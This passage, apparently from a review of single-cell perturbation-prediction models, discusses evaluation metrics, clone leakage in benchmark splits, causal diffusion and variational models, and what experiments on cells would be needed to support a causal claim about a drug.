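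scGPT could also partly separate knockdowns that cause chromosomal instability from those that don't. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.73, meaning that if one picks a knockdown of each kind at random, the model ranks them correctly 73% of the time. A biologist might find that useful for choosing which genes to test, even if the predicted levels of individual genes were poor.

### Do the metrics hide real progress?

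*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the disappointing results to the metrics. Most perturbations change few genes, so an error averaged over all genes mostly measures noise. If a knockdown changes 10 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit each, predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 0.01. A network that identifies all ten changes but is off by 0.1 on every gene also gets 0.01. If the score counts only the ten genes that changed, the error is 1 for predicting no change and 0.01 for the network.

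One way to calibrate the metrics used to score perturbation models is to weight each gene by how strongly the perturbation changed it. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that this approach also adds a positive control, made by resampling cells that received the same perturbation, to show how good a score could be given the noise in the data. Using metrics calibrated this way, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) attributes the earlier negative findings largely to the metrics rather than the models.

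A weighted score barely reflects errors in genes with little or no weight. In the example, a network that also wrongly predicted large changes in 100 such genes would still have a good weighted score. This matters to someone looking for a drug's side effects, but much less to someone who wants to know whether a target gene will respond.

The choice of test cases can also inflate a simple method's score. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen used what a gene did under most other perturbations to predict whether it would change, and in which direction. This majority vote was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

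### The position at the end of 2026

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 13 models, 25 datasets and 24 metrics. It includes data from the Virtual Cell Challenge, an open contest in predicting the effects of perturbations that also led to a shared set of evaluation tools.

Predicted expression levels correlated above 0.95 with measured ones in most datasets. The correlation was highest for perturbations that did very little, since most genes then keep their usual levels and a prediction of no change is nearly right. Metrics based on changes in expression instead gave higher scores for perturbations that had large effects. Adapting the foundation models to a dataset made their predictions too similar to each other, and longer training moved scGPT's predictions towards the population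 average.

Of the 13 models, PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes change when an untested gene or pair of genes is perturbed. No model consistently transferred a known response to a new cell type.

Neural networks have since become more accurate at predicting the effects of perturbing pairs of genes than adding up the single-gene effects. Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, tested a model on every pair in two screens, always predicting pairs held out of training. They compared the whole predicted cell population with the measured one, not just the averages. The model was more accurate than the other neural networks on more than about 80% of pairs, except that one rival, which learns a correction to an additive baseline, did about as well on the K562 screen. Its improvement over the additive method was clearest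 where two genes had an unexpected combined effect. It did no better than the additive method where one gene's effect dominated or both genes had the same effect.

State (Adduri and colleagues, *Cell*, 2026) is a foundation model meant to predict responses to perturbations across different kinds of cell. *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could predict if a perturbation would raise a gene's expression, lower it or leave it unchanged. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the three answers, so guessing scores 0.33. State scored 0.51 for familiar cells and genes related to those in its training data, and 0.32 for unfamiliar genes in an unfamiliar cell type. Because State predicts expression levels, these scores also depend on the rule for converting its predictions into the three answers.

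| What the model predicts | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The effect of two perturbations together, after seeing each alone | The best networks beat the sum of the single effects; the sum stays competitive if only averages matter |
| The effect of perturbing an untested gene | Networks capture some of the specific response; their lead over the average response depends on the metric |
| The effect of a known perturbation in a new cell type | No method is reliable |

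Researchers have not agreed on how to weigh the metrics. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, says the jury is "still out". In November 2026, Zhang, Yang and Li wrote in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* that the independent benchmarks showed modest or task-dependent advantages for pretrained models, with clearer gains on calibrated metrics.

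### Relatives in the training set

The resemblance between sister cells, which the barcoding studies used, can make a model's test score misleading. If a cell is in the test set and its sister is in the training set, the model can score well by matching the two and predicting the sister's fate.

Cang and Sun (2026), in *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, show how to estimate this leakage before training anything. They first calculate exposure, the share of test cells that have a relative in the training set. If an analyst splits the cells at random into $K$ equal parts and tests on one part at a time, a cell from a clone of $m$ cells has exposure

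$$\epsilon = 1 - K^{-(m-1)}$$

With five parts, this is 80% for a clone of two cells and 99.8% for a clone of five. They then measure retrievability, which is how often an exposed cell's nearest neighbour by gene expression in the training data is one of its relatives.

They applied this to two experiments from one study. In one, mouse blood-forming cells developed into different cell types. In the other, researchers reprogrammed connective tissue cells into another type. The model had to predict each cell's fate from its early RNA.

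| | Blood-forming cells | Reprogrammed cells |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 33% | 72% |
| Retrievability | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy when relatives are in both sets | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy on entirely new clones | 71.9% | 55.8% |

Exposure does not inflate scores much if related cells no longer look alike. In lung cancer cells that had survived the drug osimertinib, exposure was 94%, but more than 99% of the exposed cells had an unrelated cell as their nearest neighbour. Scores hardly changed when Cang and Sun held out whole clones.

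Leakage can also change a medical conclusion. Cang and Sun used brain immune cells from 85 people, 40 of whom had dementia. With a random split of the cells, a model diagnosed about 74 people correctly. When all of a person's cells stayed on the same side of the split, the number fell to 59. Always answering "no dementia" would have been right for 45. When Cang and Sun shuffled the diagnoses among the people, so that there was nothing about dementia to learn, the random split still gave about 75 correct answers.

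The dementia test is on rung 1 because nobody assigned the disease. The reprogramming test is on rung 2 because it concerns which early states lead to which fates after one treatment. Keeping clones together makes these scores more trustworthy but does not move either test to a higher rung.

### Models with causal structure built in

The model that Lorch and colleagues tested on gene pairs is called a latent causal diffusion. It describes a cell's state $x$, the underlying activity of each gene, by an equation for how it changes over time:

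$$dx = f(x)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The function $f$ represents how the genes regulate each other, and $dW$ adds random fluctuations. A perturbation changes $f$, and the cells settle into a new steady state. The model treats each sequenced cell as a noisy measurement of a cell in that state. This lets the model include feedback loops, but makes it less suited to genes whose expression is still changing, such as those in the cell cycle.

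The function $f$ is a neural network, so it does not directly show which genes regulate which. Lorch and colleagues approximate it with a table of direct effects between genes. They compare each perturbation's initial push on the cell with the cell's final state. If gene A activates B and B activates C, knocking down A eventually lowers both B and C, but the knockdown acts directly only on A. The table should therefore have links from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. A plain comparison of treated and control cells would list C among the genes that A affects.

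The recovered links were checked in three ways. In simulated linear systems with known links, no measurement noise and every gene perturbed, the method separated positive, negative and absent effects with a median area under the curve of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the kind of network. In a genome-wide K562 screen, several groups of closely linked genes matched known pathways. For 33 of the 50 strongest links (66%), knocking down the first gene changed the second, compared with 14% of gene pairs in general.

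The training data from the screen already included those knockdowns, so Lorch and colleagues retrained the model without them. For the 25 strongest links the retrained model predicted, the second gene was still 2.7 times as likely to change as in the average pair.

This is good evidence for rung 2 claims that one gene affects another. It is weaker evidence that the effect is direct, because a false link from A to C would pass the same test. To check whether the effect is direct, an experimenter would have to knock down A while holding B fixed. Even if C still changed, the effect would be direct only relative to the 1,000 genes in the model, since an unmeasured gene might lie between A and C.

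One could also use the equation to answer a rung 3 question by simulating the same cell with and without a perturbation under the same random fluctuations. But reversing the sign of the fluctuations in one simulation would pair the cells differently without changing either population, so none of the scores could distinguish the two pairings.

*Learning genetic perturbation effects with variational causal inference* (Liu, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) describes SCCVAE, a neural network with a structural causal model inside it. The network compresses a control cell into background factors for 512 groups of genes, called modules. A perturbation shifts some or all of the modules, the shifts spread along a learned causal graph, and the network converts the result back into gene expression.

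Liu and colleagues tested it on 279 knockdowns in K562 cells, holding out a fifth of them at a time. It matched the spread of the measured populations better than GEARS and scGPT. The linear model from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had a smaller error for the average cell but cannot predict the spread. However, Liu and colleagues set the strength of each held-out knockdown by comparing predictions with that knockdown's average measured expression. They argue that this is unavoidable, because knockdowns vary in efficiency and one number cannot supply the whole pattern of changes. Still, the test is easier than predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

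To assess the graph, they swapped it for others and compared predictions. The table gives the distance between predicted and measured populations, where lower is better, and the correlation of the average changes, where higher is better:

| Graph inside the model | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned during training | 0.229 | 0.498 |
| Inferred beforehand from control cells | 0.231 | 0.461 |
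| None | 0.232 | 0.435 |
| Random | 0.268 | 0.538 |

A random graph does worst on distance and best on correlation, so the ranking depends on the metric here too. The learned graph does only slightly better on distance than no graph.

Good predictions would not show that the learned arrows are correct. Suppose module 1 drives module 2 with a strength of 0.8, and a knockdown directly shifts only module 1, by 1. Module 2 then changes by 0.8. If module 2 instead drives module 1 with the same strength, and the knockdown directly shifts module 2 by 0.8 and module 1 by 0.36, the total changes are again 1 in module 1 and 0.8 in module 2. With noise of the right size, both versions also produce the same spread of cells. A model that can choose the shifts freely can therefore fit the same experiments with the arrow in either direction. Knowing that the knockdown directly affects only module 1 would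 determine the direction.

### Testing explanations

A model can also produce an explanation, such as a chain of genes leading from a drug to its effect. Kim and colleagues built PertReasonQA, a set of questions that tests both the answer and the explanation. Each reference explanation is a path through databases of known interactions, and it must fit the measured result. For example, if a drug activates a protein that inhibits gene G, the path fits only if G's level fell.

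They also trained a language model, PertReasonLM, on such paths. The training raised its balanced accuracy from 0.36 to 0.70. On a smaller version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.44 without special training.

Kim and colleagues counted a reason as correct if it formed a connected chain and included at least half of the links in the reference path. They ran the test with and without candidate pathways in the prompt:

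| | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no pathways given | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| PertReasonLM, no pathways given | 42.4% | 11.1% |
| Untrained model, pathways given | 2.6% | 52.6% |
| PertReasonLM, pathways given | 0.8% | 27.7% |

When PertReasonLM isn't given pathways, it often predicts the outcome correctly but gives a chain that doesn't match the reference. Even the untrained model recovers 84% of the reference links when pathways are provided, but its answers are little better than guesses, so it can repeat a plausible chain without working out what the chain implies.

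A reason that doesn't match the reference may still be true. An expert checked 160 reference paths against the literature and judged 58% supported, 39% uncertain and 3% unsupported. More than one path may also fit the same result. If a drug lowers G, it may have blocked an activator of G or switched on an inhibitor. The answers that PertReasonQA checks are on rung 2, but matching a reference path shows only that a reason agrees with earlier conclusions. To test whether the drug acts through that path, an experimenter would have to disable a gene along it and see whether the drug still lowers G.

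Another approach is to inspect the network itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that two models can get similar scores while computing different things. In one test, a method that looked up similar cells recovered 81% of a network's gain in accuracy but reproduced only 22% of what the network computed. They also found that common methods for inferring gene regulation from a network can instead pick up how many molecules the laboratory sequenced or how common a gene is.

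Callahan, Beckwith and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Cells as Causal World Models*, propose four criteria for judging virtual cells. Researchers can test them on different kinds of evidence:

| Criterion | What a researcher can compare | Rung reached |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention validity | Predicted and measured populations after a perturbation | 2 |
| Trajectory faithfulness | Predicted and measured changes over time | 1 for undisturbed cells, 2 after a perturbation |
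| Mechanistic alignment | The model's links and curated pathways | None directly; the pathways rest on mixed evidence |
| Counterfactual consistency | Predictions and simulated or experimental effects | 3 in a simulator, 2 in real cells |

Counterfactual consistency is a rung 3 test in a simulator because a researcher can run one simulated cell twice with the same random numbers. Passing that test shows that a method would work on real cells if they behaved like the simulator. Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes in real cells, and they want models to report high uncertainty for questions far from their training data. A model should also report uncertainty for some questions close to its training data. In the dish of tumour cells, a model trained on both arms of the trial should still give a range for the probability of necessity.

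### The case for ambition

Noutahi and colleagues argue that virtual cells can predict and explain without simulating every molecule. A human cell contains about 100 trillion atoms, too many to simulate, but automated laboratories now produce huge amounts of experimental data. Their company, Recursion, can image about 2.2 million samples a week. They propose training models on such data and using them to suggest a small set of key interactions behind each response. For example, a virtual cell might predict that the cancer drug vorinostat raises the activity of tumour-suppressing genes and attribute this to the enzymes the drug blocks. Researchers would then run the experiments most likely to prove the model wrong and retrain it on the results.

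They judge an explanation by whether it supports causal reasoning and suggests useful experiments, not by whether it agrees with textbooks. They define prediction as estimating outcomes under intervention, which puts it on rung 2, where experiments can correct a model's mistakes. The causal hierarchy does not rule out that programme.

Some results support the view that explanations help prediction. Training PertReasonLM on reasons as well as answers raised its balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.68, and extra training on answers alone did not match this gain. But for pairs of genes, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.54.

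### "The model shows that drug D acts through gene G"

Suppose a virtual cell produces this claim about the tumour cells in the dish, and that D supposedly kills by blocking the protein made from G. The model's prediction may change when a user deletes G from its input, but that is evidence about the model's calculations. The support has to come from experiments on cells:

| Experiment | Result that would support the claim | What it would count against |
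|---|---|---|
| Give D to randomly chosen cells | G's protein becomes less active, and deaths rise from 20% to 60% | D does not affect G |
| Reduce the protein's activity by the same amount without D | About 60% die | The protein's activity falls only because the cells are dying |
| Give D to cells that have lost G | 60% die with or without D | D also kills by another route |
| Give D to cells whose G protein works normally but cannot bind D | 20% die with or without D | D kills by binding to something else |

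A researcher needs more than one of these. In a different cell line, for example, cells that had lost G might survive D only because G's protein was the channel that let D in. Reducing the protein's activity without D would then kill no extra cells. These results support the model if it predicted them before anyone ran the experiments, especially if rival explanations predicted something else.

All four experiments are on rung 2, and together they would justify saying that D raises the death rate in these cells, at this dose, by blocking G's protein. That conclusion depends on the altered cells being otherwise normal. Cells that have lived without G for weeks may have adjusted in ways that change how they respond to D, so a method that removes the protein within hours would be a useful check.

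Other parts of the claim would remain assumptions. If the death rate among cells with the altered protein is 20% both with and without D, D may have no other action, or it may kill 5% of cells by another route and save a different 5%. If the rate were 25% with D, some of its effect would bypass G, and working out what share passes through G in normal cells would require the cross-world assumption from mediation analysis.

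The experiments also don't show whether a particular cell that died would have lived without D. Calculating a single value for the probability that it would have lived requires monotonicity, meaning that blocking G's protein never saves a cell, and no experiment in the table shows this.
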